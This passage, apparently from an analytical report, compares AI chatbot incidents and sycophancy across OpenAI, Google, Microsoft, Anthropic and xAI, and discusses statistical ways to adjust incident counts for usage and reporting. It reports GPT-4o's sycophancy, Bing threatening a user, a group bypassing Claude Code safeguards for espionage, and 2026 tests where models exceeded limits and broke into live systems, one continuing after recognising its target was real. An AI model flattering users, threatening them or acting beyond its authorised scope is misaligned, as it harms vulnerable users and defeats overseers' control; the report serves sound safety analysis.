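The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and found the updated GPT-5 clearly better than GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. In OpenAI's automated test on difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave a satisfactory answer 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. Much of the improvement therefore came after August, and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 had not in itself solved the problem. OpenAI chose these conversations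 because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the August version would have done much better in ordinary use.

### The retirement of GPT-4o and the promised tests

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users complained that the new model lacked the rapport they had with the old one and could not follow the private language they had developed with it. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October, Altman promised a version of ChatGPT with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o.

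OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying customers could choose it. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could continue to use the model through the company's API.

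In the same announcement, OpenAI said that feedback from users who liked GPT-4o had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. But user approval had also misled the company in April 2025, so it especially needed a test for sycophancy that didn't depend on that approval.

OpenAI does seem to have built a test for sycophancy. In August 2025 it said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when it left ChatGPT, so the company must have scored several models on the same scale. In October 2025 OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models, and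 published results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

The promise to let such results block a release is harder to check, because outsiders can see the published scores but not what score would have stopped the launch. The low result for the August version of GPT-5 suggests that either the early tests were too narrow or OpenAI accepted a known weakness. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI said it was still working on better measures of how its models handle emotional distress, which makes the first explanation more likely.

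Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University, working independently of OpenAI, also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but said it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

### The April update and the later harms

The dates mostly don't support treating the April update as the cause of the deaths and delusions described in the lawsuits. The update was ChatGPT's default model for only about four days. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, and in March OpenAI's leaders had already received the puzzling emails from users who felt uniquely understood.

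The plaintiffs mostly don't blame the update either. In the petition, their lawyers say that the harms arose "in or after April 2025", which has to include Raine's death on 11 April. The plaintiffs object to the design of GPT-4o as a whole, and Raine's parents and the plaintiffs in the Soelberg case trace the danger to its launch in May 2024. Neither the petition's case summaries nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify anyone harmed by HH during its four days. Dated chat logs could still provide evidence of such harm, for example if a user's delusions had clearly worsened over that weekend.

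The thumbs reward can't fully explain the sycophancy either. If OpenAI introduced it in the April update, it played no part in training GG, which was already sycophantic in March, so something else in GPT-4o's training must have favoured agreement. OpenAI's practice of judging versions partly by how often users came back is a plausible cause, but the company has not published a comparable account of how it trained GG.

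The update is more important as evidence of what OpenAI knew. In its postmortem on 2 May, the company wrote that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky actions. By then it had restored GG, which Altman had implied was too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained the default until August. OpenAI was working on safeguards during those months, and in June its head of safety systems presented plans for protecting vulnerable users. Still, OpenAI had just described the danger clearly, so it had strong reason to give up some of GG's gains in mathematics and coding for a less flattering version.

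## Other incidents at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

The GPT-4o update is one of a number of incidents at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The table lists the main ones between 2023 and 2025. Many of the dates and descriptions come from the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* and *Anthropic* pages.

| Date | Company | Incident | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
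| February 2023 | Microsoft | Bing's new chatbot threatens users | Behaviour |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | A bug shows ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and payment details; Italy's privacy regulator acts against the service | Software fault |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer cites court cases that ChatGPT invented | Behaviour |
| February 2024 | Google | Gemini draws historical figures with the wrong ethnicity | Behaviour |
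| May 2024 | Google | AI Overviews in Google Search recommends glue on pizza | Behaviour |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Scarlett Johansson objects to a ChatGPT voice resembling hers, and OpenAI suspends it | Product decision |
| November 2024 | Google | Gemini tells a student to die | Behaviour |
| December 2024 | Microsoft | Microsoft sues over Storm-2139, a network that used stolen credentials to make deepfakes | Misuse, self-disclosed |
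| April 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic reports an influence operation, fraud and malware | Misuse, self-disclosed |
| July to September 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | Shared conversations turn up in search engines | Product design |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic reports extortion, ransomware sales and North Korean job schemes | Misuse, self-disclosed |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic reports espionage by a state-linked group | Misuse, self-disclosed |

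### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. When Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, asked what it knew about him, it called him "a threat to my security and privacy", according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Microsoft blamed such replies on chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and on the model's tendency to match the tone of the questions, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing in more than 169 countries. The company then limited testers to five messages per conversation and 50 a day, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023).

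The limit was a sensible quick fix for confusion in long chats, and Microsoft later raised it to six turns. The limit suits von Hagen's case less well. He had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, and the chatbot could search the web, so its hostile replies may have come from what it found about him. Two years later, Grok 4 picked up the name "MechaHitler" from web searches in much the same way. Tone-matching also returned in 2025, when xAI deliberately instructed Grok to do it, in instructions the company later retired.

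Microsoft had given access only to a limited group, so the number of users explains little here. In its post, the company argued that it could improve such a product only by letting people use it, and noted that 71% of users had given the AI answers a thumbs-up. But an approval rate can't reveal a rare threat, and there had been an earlier warning. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had rattled users months before the launch.

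The AI Incident Database lists Microsoft as both developer and deployer in this case. OpenAI, which supplied the model, appears only among the parties harmed.

### ChatGPT's data leak and the Italian order

On 20 March 2023, a bug in open-source software that OpenAI used let some people see the titles of other users' chats. It may also have revealed the payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, according to TechRadar's *When ChatGPT went down it might have taken your credit card details*. That information included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, as OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and notified the people affected.

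At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the absence of an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

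The leak was an ordinary software fault, similar to those at many web services, and provides almost no evidence about the model. The complaint about training data would have applied to most of OpenAI's rivals, which also trained on text from the web, so OpenAI probably received the order partly because ChatGPT was prominent. The missing age check is better evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI added one within weeks once a regulator insisted and could presumably have done so before.

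### Google's images, search answers and hostile reply

In February 2024, Gemini's image generator depicted German soldiers of 1943 and American founding fathers as people of colour. The feature had been available for about three weeks. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and began restoring that ability in August, with a new image model.

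A tester who tried a few historical prompts would probably have found this problem, so it fits the care explanation better than the scale explanation.

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, generated answers above the search results, to users across the United States. One answer recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Another recommended eating a small rock every day, advice that came from the satirical site The Onion. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, blamed satire, forum posts and questions that few reliable pages address. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts.

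Reid wrote that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries with an AI Overview. That figure doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong, because bad advice about pizza doesn't necessarily violate a content policy. She also pointed out that practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Google Search receives so many odd questions that testers could never try them all, so this is one of the better cases for the scale explanation. Google could more easily have foreseen that a system drawing on Reddit would sometimes repeat a joke as fact.

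In November 2024, Gemini replied "please die" to a graduate student in Michigan who was using it for homework about ageing. Google called the reply nonsensical, acknowledged that it broke the company's policies and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. The reply went to one person, but news outlets around the world reported it. Google did not publish a technical cause.

A single bizarre reply among an enormous number of conversations is roughly what to expect from a chatbot that very rarely fails. But without a technical explanation, outsiders can't tell whether Google's tests should have caught it.

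### Shared conversations in search engines

In the summer of 2025, conversations that users had shared from several chatbots appeared in search results. The companies offered nearly the same feature at about the same time but configured it differently, so the episode is close to a natural experiment on design choices.

The share button saves a snapshot of a conversation at its own web address. Users typically send the link to a friend or colleague, but anyone who has it can open the page. Search engines can find the page if the company lists it in a directory for them or somebody posts the link publicly.

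OpenAI let users tick a box that made a shared ChatGPT conversation discoverable. The only apparent warning about search engines was in small grey type (CPO Magazine). OpenAI had also stated on its website at one point that shared links were "not designed to show up in public search results" (Windows Central, *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*). When Fast Company found thousands of conversations on Google, OpenAI first defended its labelling as "sufficiently clear" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). On 31 July OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option because it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

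*Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI automatically published shared conversations on Grok's website, where search engines could index them, without asking users to opt in or warning them. Search engines listed more than 370,000 of these conversations, including medical and psychological questions and at least one password. A few weeks earlier, Elon Musk had used OpenAI's embarrassment over a similar feature to promote Grok, so xAI clearly knew how this kind of feature could go wrong. xAI did not immediately reply to Fortune's request for comment.

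About 600 shared Claude conversations appeared on Google and Bing in September 2025, according to Tech2's *Claude's private chats turned up on Google*. Anthropic had tried to keep shared conversations out of search results by giving search engines no directory of them and blocking crawlers, the programs that search engines use to read web pages. In MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*, an Anthropic spokesman said that users had posted links to the conversations online.

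The raw numbers could still reflect how many people used each chatbot and how often they shared conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough way to adjust for this. It collects shared conversations whose links were recorded by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, so it gives some idea of how many links from each chatbot were circulating in public.

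Estimates of the number of ChatGPT conversations in search results vary widely. Early reports counted about 4,500. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) puts the number that OpenAI removed from Google at nearly 50,000, and Nolan's *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (2026) gives a total of almost 100,000.

| Chatbot | Shared conversations in search engines, 2025 | Conversations that Yan and colleagues collected | Search-engine conversations for each one collected |
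| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Nearly 50,000 to almost 100,000 | 102,740 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Grok | More than 370,000 | 14,415 | About 26 |
| Claude | About 600 | 946 | About 0.6 |

These ratios are crude because different people counted the conversations at different times, and Yan and colleagues could not date the Claude conversations. But even if Grok's ratio were ten times too high, it would still be more than double the others. User numbers lead to the same conclusion. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, or one conversation for every 7,000 users if we count 100,000 conversations. At that rate, Grok would have needed about 2.6 billion weekly users to reach 370,000. Scale therefore fails to explain Grok's count, and xAI's decision to publish shared conversations by default is a much better explanation.

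The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is less clear, because Claude's total was far smaller than ChatGPT's but the ratios are similar. Anthropic's crawler block may therefore have been less effective than it appears from the raw totals.

The problem returned at Anthropic in July 2026, when Reddit users found at least 200 Claude conversations through Google, according to TechSpot. Some reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* describes a likely technical reason:

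1. A file on Claude's website told crawlers not to open shared conversations.
2. The pages themselves carried a "noindex" instruction, which tells search engines not to list them.
3. A crawler that obeyed the file never opened the pages, so it never read the instruction.
4. If the crawler found the link on another website, Google could still list the address.

Search Engine Journal checked the pages on 27 July and couldn't establish whether the noindex instruction was already there when the conversations appeared. The same day, some of the documents and small apps that people had made with Claude were still in Google's search results, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026). They included business plans and a planning document for a clinical trial.

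Anthropic gave essentially the same defence as in 2025, that links become discoverable only when people share them. The defence is partly fair, since Anthropic can't stop a recipient from posting a link, but it is weaker the second time because Google had long warned website owners that blocking crawlers from a page doesn't keep it out of search results. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* now advises users to "treat a public link as public" and promises a noindex instruction on every shared page, which will work only if crawlers can read it.

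In 2023, Google stopped conversations with Bard, its earlier chatbot, from appearing in search results, and all three companies could have learned from this. Meta took longer to act. Its AI app let people publish conversations to a public feed, apparently often by accident, and Nolan reports that the company still allowed search engines to list shared conversations as of August 2025. MediaPost suggests that xAI deleted Grok's sharing feature, but this may be wrong, because Yan and colleagues' data include shared Grok conversations from as late as October 2025.

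OpenAI's response was the clearest of the three, since it dropped the option within days and asked search engines to remove the pages. Digital Digging still found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Internet Archive after the clean-up. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports a larger total that includes other chatbots. According to julian-b.xyz's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025), these included Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen, and Google had never listed several providers' conversations.

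Incident counts reflect almost none of these differences. The AI Incident Database covers the share features of six companies in one entry, which adds one incident each to the records of xAI and Anthropic. The OECD's automated monitor has a separate entry for the July 2026 case, *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026), which attributes the exposure to inadequate privacy safeguards.

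### Anthropic's misuse reports

Much of Anthropic's record for 2025 comes from its own reports. In April it described several kinds of misuse it had detected in March. One was a paid influence operation with more than 100 social media bots. The others involved leaked security camera passwords, a recruitment fraud in Eastern Europe, and a novice developing malware. Anthropic banned the accounts but couldn't confirm whether anyone had used the results.

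In August Anthropic reported extortion campaigns, ransomware sales, and North Korean schemes to obtain IT jobs. The AI Incident Database's *Claude* page links that report to harm at healthcare organisations, government agencies and religious institutions.

Anthropic reported the largest case in November. It said a group it linked to the Chinese state had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, its programming tool, and used the tool for espionage against roughly 30 targets. Claude reportedly did 80–90% of the work before Anthropic detected and blocked the activity.

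The November and April cases have the most reports of any 2025 incidents in which the database lists Anthropic only as the developer. Both entries rest on Anthropic's own findings, and without them outsiders might never have learned that the people involved were using Claude. The company's other 2025 entries include the shared conversations and a mistake in a copyright case. Anthropic's lawyers admitted that Claude had put wrong titles and authors' names into an expert witness's citations, and apologised to the court.

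The espionage case and Grok's antisemitic posts each add one incident and 34 reports to a company's record. But Anthropic caught other people misusing its product, while xAI's product abused people in public without anyone breaking into it. Comparing totals would therefore penalise Anthropic for disclosing the misuse it found.

Anthropic deserves some credit, but its safeguards failed to stop the group at first, and nearly all the details come from the company itself. Anthropic can also benefit from such reports, because they show how capable Claude is and how closely the company watches for abuse. The database can understate what a company discloses as well as overstate it. For example, its editors recorded the various schemes in the April report as a single incident, although the schemes had little in common except their use of Claude.

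### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of an internal cybersecurity test and reached live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the activity. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests with the security firm Irregular. One model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while another stopped. The AI Incident Database also lists unsanctioned actions on the live internet by both companies' agents during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. These are all behaviour incidents, unlike most of what Anthropic had disclosed in 2025. The database's editors gave each of the three Anthropic cases its own entry, whereas a developer that never ran such tests, or kept the results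 to itself, could have had no entries. A clean record is therefore good evidence of safety only when outsiders know that the company looks for failures and publishes what it finds.

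## Whether incident counts differ once usage is taken into account

A developer with a short record may have a safe product, few users, or users whose bad experiences never reach a journalist. These possibilities correspond to the three terms of an identity:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

Exposure is the amount of use, the harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of use, and the reporting propensity is the chance that a harmful event is recorded. Each of the three invented chatbots below has ten recorded incidents.

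| Chatbot | Conversations | Harmful conversations per million | Chance that one enters the record | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 billion | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| B | 100 million | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| C | 100 million | 1 | 10% | 10 |

B causes ten times as much harm per conversation as A or C, but the incident counts don't show this. Dividing each count by the number of conversations separates A from B but gives B and C the same rate, because the result is the harm rate multiplied by the likelihood that a harm is reported. Good usage figures therefore correct for differences in usage but not for differences in reporting.

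Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to measure both incidents and usage for self-driving cars, for which California collects collision reports and mileage. The AIID had only 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months and an average reporting delay of 170 days. The researchers' method corrects for exposure, delays and press attention, but they still judged it inadequate for determining risk unless experts interpret the results. They had no measure comparable to mileage for deepfakes, so they estimated exposure from the GitHub stars of eight open-source tools.

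Chatbots fall somewhere between these two cases. Companies publish user numbers, but seldom how much people use the product or for what.

### User numbers for five chatbots

ChatGPT has the best usage data. Mengesha and colleagues use figures of 300 million weekly users for January 2025 and about 850 million for December. OpenAI reported 500 million in April and 800 million in October, which fits that growth. Based on these figures, the average for the year appears to be roughly 600 million.

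The usual figures for Gemini and Meta AI count monthly users. State officials put Meta AI at nearly a billion monthly users in May 2025. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month is a weekly user in only about one week out of four. Meta AI could therefore have had anything from about 230 million weekly users to nearly a billion. Meta has built it into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where many people probably try it in passing.

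Web traffic gives a rough upper limit on weekly users of Grok and Claude. Mengesha and colleagues cite data in which ChatGPT's share of visits to the main chatbots had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025. If its share averaged 65% over the year and visits are proportional to users, its rivals together had about 320 million weekly users, with Gemini the largest. The estimate leaves out assistants inside other products, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp and Grok's replies on X.

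The right measure of exposure also depends on the incident. People who saw Google's advice to put glue on pizza were using Google Search, so the number of Gemini users is the wrong denominator. Many people who saw Grok's antisemitic posts were reading X and had never typed a prompt. Some of Meta's incidents have little to do with Meta AI. "When scams circulate on platforms like Facebook or Instagram, Meta gets implicated," the AI Incident Database editor Daniel Atherton told Booth (2026) in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, though the reports don't identify the tool the scammers used. The database also has an entry on the methane turbines that power xAI's data centre in Memphis, which expose the neighbours to harm whether or not they use Grok.

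The choice of usage unit affects incident rates even for ChatGPT alone. Its weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, but Trout and colleagues found that daily messages rose 5.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. If the two series cover similar periods, messages per user about doubled, so a constant rate of harm per message would mean about twice as much harm per user.

### Incidents per user

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer has 40 recorded incidents and 800 million users, and a smaller one has 6 incidents and 30 million users. The larger developer has 5 incidents per 100 million users and the smaller one has 20. The smaller developer's rate is therefore four times as high, even though it has less than a sixth as many incidents.

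With only six incidents, chance alone could have produced much of that difference. The usual 95% interval for the ratio is 4 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/6)), or about 1.7 to 9.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 1/6 term, so a more complete record of the larger developer would hardly narrow the interval.

| Assumption | Smaller developer's rate relative to the larger one's | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
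| Equal reporting and equal use per person | 4.0 | 1.7 to 9.4 |
| The smaller developer's failures are three times as likely to enter the record | 1.3 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| The larger developer's users send twice as many messages each (rate per message) | 8.0 | 3.4 to 18.9 |

The second row no longer shows a clear difference between the two developers, and the third shows a difference twice as large as the original. The assumptions behind both rows are plausible. The intervals also assume that incidents happen independently, which is too optimistic when one bad instruction can lead to several entries.

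Cybernews counted 35 incidents for ChatGPT in 2025 and 11 each for Grok, Claude and Gemini, according to TechRound. With 600 million weekly users, ChatGPT's rate is 5.8 incidents per 100 million weekly users. A chatbot with 11 incidents would have the same rate if it had about 190 million weekly users.

Two chatbots of that size would have needed 380 million users between them, more than the estimated 320 million for all of ChatGPT's rivals. Since Gemini was the largest rival, Grok and Claude were probably both below 190 million. They therefore probably had more recorded incidents per user than ChatGPT. How many more depends on how small they were:

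| Assumed weekly users of a chatbot with 11 incidents | Incidents per 100 million users | Rate relative to ChatGPT's | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 million | 37 | 6.3 | 3.2 to 12.4 |
| 60 million | 18 | 3.1 | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| 100 million | 11 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| 190 million | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 |

This is some evidence against the simplest scale explanation, in which every developer has about the same number of incidents per user. It gives little support to the care explanation, because Grok and Claude have the same count. If they also had similar numbers of users, xAI and Anthropic would have similar incident rates, even though Anthropic reported much of its record itself.

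The count of 11 incidents is also a poor measure of failures. Cybernews counted every entry that named the tool, and ChatGPT's 35 incidents include copyright disputes in a German court, which don't become more likely with each use of the app.

Entries that cover several companies make small chatbots look worse when incidents are counted per user. The AIID's entry on shared conversations names six companies, and another covers several AI systems that reportedly amplified false claims after the killing of Charlie Kirk. One such entry adds 0.2 incidents per 100 million users to ChatGPT's rate, but 3.3 to the rate of a chatbot with 30 million users.

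The record for 2025 is also still incomplete. Cybernews found 346 incidents, and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives 362 for the same year. The databases typically dated an incident 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after in a quarter of cases, among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates. Adding two late incidents to each chatbot's count would raise Grok's rate by 18% and ChatGPT's by 6%.

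The largest unknown is still how likely incidents are to be reported. If Grok had 60 million weekly users and its incidents were three times as likely to be reported as ChatGPT's, almost the whole gap between their incident rates would disappear. A difference that large is plausible because Grok's mistakes on X are public. Claude's failures happen mostly in private, but Anthropic publishes many of the abuses it finds, so misuse of Claude may be reported often and its bad answers rarely. Companies could fill such gaps from their own logs, but the risk of lawsuits discourages them. As an example of that risk, the AI Incident Database cites a March 2026 trial over social media addiction, in which a jury found Meta and Google liable while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

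The shared conversations in search engines allowed a better comparison than hateful replies or dangerous advice, which are not indexed in this way. Anyone could count the shared pages without waiting for a complaint or a news story.

Within one company, it is easier to see incident counts rise with use. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports a dramatic rise in incidents associated with OpenAI in 2023, just after the launch of ChatGPT. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counts 20 AIID incidents with OpenAI as the deployer by May 2024, still fewer than Tesla's 39, Facebook's 36 and Google's 28. Cybernews found 35 that named ChatGPT in 2025 alone. The two counts use different categories, and press interest in OpenAI grew along with its audience, so the increase can't be attributed to use alone. But the rise began when the public first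 got access to ChatGPT, which makes a sudden loss of care an unlikely explanation.

### Incidents and use across the industry

The finding by Trout and colleagues that use grew much faster than incidents across the industry depends on what went into their two indexes:

| Incident index | Usage index |
| --- | --- |
| AIID entries on generative AI | ChatGPT's weekly users |
| OpenAI's moderation figures, including notices under EU law and reports of child sexual exploitation | Gemini's monthly users |
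| Anthropic's account bans and reports of child sexual exploitation | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits over generative AI, 173 in all | Text and other data that models processed |
| | Companies' spending on access to models (counted twice) |

The incident and usage indexes are averages of series set to 1 in 2023 where the data allowed. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about a fifth of their 2023 level.

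Trout and colleagues then repeated the calculation, leaving out each of the nine series in turn, and the ratio ended at between 11% and 31% of its starting level. When they left out each possible pair of series, the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 versions. It rose sharply in the version without the AIID and the lawsuits, which used only what OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed about themselves.

Trout and colleagues attribute that exception partly to missing data, which is reasonable. Anthropic, for example, made no reports of child sexual exploitation in 2023, and a growth rate from zero is undefined. But the exception also shows that the fall depends on including at least one of the two series that come from journalists and litigants, so the fall could partly reflect the underreporting they suspect.

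One of the published results is hard to reproduce. Leaving out ChatGPT's user numbers raises the usage index from 19.3 to 33.6, but removing one of four or more positive numbers can raise a simple average by at most a third, in this case to about 26. The discrepancy probably comes from how the index handles missing years, since the series on ChatGPT messages begins only in 2024. The direction of the trend is more credible than the exact figures.

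The incident index also combines harm that happened, abuse that a company stopped, and allegations in court. A company can even raise the index by repairing a mistake. Trout and colleagues had to exclude OpenAI's bulk removal of searchable chat links, which would otherwise have made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. They acknowledge that the index is a weak measure of how often AI goes wrong.

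The usage index is also flawed because the amount of processing can grow much faster than the number of occasions for harm. Newer "reasoning" models process far more text to answer the same question, and Google runs AI on ordinary searches. The largest fall is in AIID incidents relative to companies' spending on models, which dropped to 8.7% of its 2023 level as spending grew 25-fold. But most of the recorded incidents involve consumers, and the spending figure doesn't measure consumer use.

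The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer with a commercial interest in showing that others can insure AI profitably. But the study also warns that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, so it isn't simply an advertisement.

The study pools the whole industry, so it can't be used to rank developers, but it does suggest a reason to compare them only within the same year. If recorded incidents per unit of use really fell by 80% in two years, a company that gained most of its users in 2023 would look worse when the years are combined than one that gained most of its users in 2025, even if the two had been equally safe in each year. Combining the years would therefore favour latecomers such as xAI over OpenAI.

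### Asking about one kind of harm

Mengesha and colleagues avoid mixing unlike harms by starting with a precise question. Their SORT framework specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The resulting question has the form "Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?"

In their self-harm example, the subjects are Americans' conversations with chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support, the risk event is a harmful answer, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The number of risk events depends enormously on the source:

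| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIID entries that match the question | 2 | 12 |
| Harmful events attributed to those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD's monitor without duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 |
| Estimate from OpenAI's figures, user numbers and web traffic | 2.4 million | 4 million |

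Two AIID entries account for nearly all of the jump in the second row. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. A language model estimated the harm in each entry and turned these two general reports into thousands of harmful events, even though OpenAI's statement did not include a count of bad answers.

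Most of the OECD's 77 entries for 2025 were repeated stories, lawsuits over earlier events, or general reports about how chatbots behave, rather than new incidents.

The estimate in the last row doesn't rely on news reports, but it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of the answers were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The estimated harm rate therefore falls only because OpenAI changed models twice. The percentages come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the estimate of millions of harmful conversations is probably too high.

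Finally, the framework classifies each kind of harm by whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling. For self-harm, the most likely result is "mitigating", meaning more exposure but less harm per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues give a 10% probability to "escalating", where both rise, and a 32% probability to no clear classification.

Researchers could use the same kind of question to compare developers if each one published how many such conversations it had and how often an agreed test found the answers bad. This would work less well for misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and their failures go unreported. User numbers are a poor substitute, since a chatbot could gain 100 million law-abiding users without becoming more useful to scammers. Malicious use makes up more than half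 of the AIID's incidents for 2025, so even perfect user figures would be the wrong measure of exposure for most of that year's record.

Research on self-driving cars shows what a sound comparison would require. Lin and colleagues describe a study that compared crashes by Waymo's robotaxis over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Such a study also has to match the roads, cities and driving conditions, and severe crashes are so rare that proving a difference may take hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo could supply the mileage because it ran the cars, which also gave it an interest in the result. Chatbot developers likewise hold the conversation logs and have an interest in the result, so outsiders would need enough access to check any harm rate a developer published about itself.

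### Comparing the mix of incidents

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, but they often don't know how many people took the drug or how many side effects went unreported. Analysts therefore compare the mix of reports across drugs, a method called disproportionality analysis. If 10% of the reports about one drug concern liver damage, compared with 2% for other drugs, the first drug deserves a closer look however many people take it.

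To see how this would work for chatbots, suppose that in the earlier invented example, four of the larger developer's 40 incidents and three of the smaller developer's six involve hateful output.

| | Hateful output | All other incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller developer | 3 | 3 |
| Larger developer | 4 | 36 |

The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio, which here is (3/3) ÷ (4/36) = 9. The smaller developer's ratio of hateful-output incidents to other incidents is nine times the larger developer's. The 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 60.

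The calculation does not require user numbers. Each number in a developer's row is that developer's exposure multiplied by a harm rate and a reporting propensity, so dividing one number in the row by the other cancels the exposure. Reporting propensity also cancels when the two developers' ratios are compared, provided that hateful output is more likely than other failures to reach the news by the same factor at both.

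That condition probably doesn't hold here. Grok publishes its replies on X, so its hateful output is much easier to notice than a privacy failure in its app, while both kinds of failure are hard to see in a private chatbot. After July 2025, journalists also had a good reason to look for more hateful posts from Grok. Drug-safety analysts see the same pattern when publicity about a side effect leads to more reports of it.

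The ratio also compares a developer's failures only with its other failures. If the smaller developer's products failed ten times as often as its rival's in every category, the mix would be the same and the ratio would be 1. Disclosure can also lower the ratio. If the smaller developer published six reports of misuse, its other incidents would rise from three to nine and the ratio would drop from 9 to 3, with no change in its chatbot. A company like Anthropic, which publishes many such reports, would seem to have a smaller problem with its model's behaviour than it had.

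Drug databases hold millions of reports, whereas Grok, Claude and Gemini have 11 incidents each for 2025. With so few incidents, the method could show little beyond what is already clear from the entries. xAI's main incidents involve Grok's public output, and Anthropic's involve other people's use of Claude. This pattern fits the product and audience explanation, but it fits weak safeguards at xAI equally well.

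A common screening rule in drug safety flags a side effect when it has at least three reports and makes up at least twice the usual share of a drug's reports. Regulators treat a flag only as a reason to investigate, and use other evidence, such as clinical trials, to determine whether the drug caused the effect. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent of a trial is to give each one the same prompts.

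## Tests that give every developer's chatbot the same prompts

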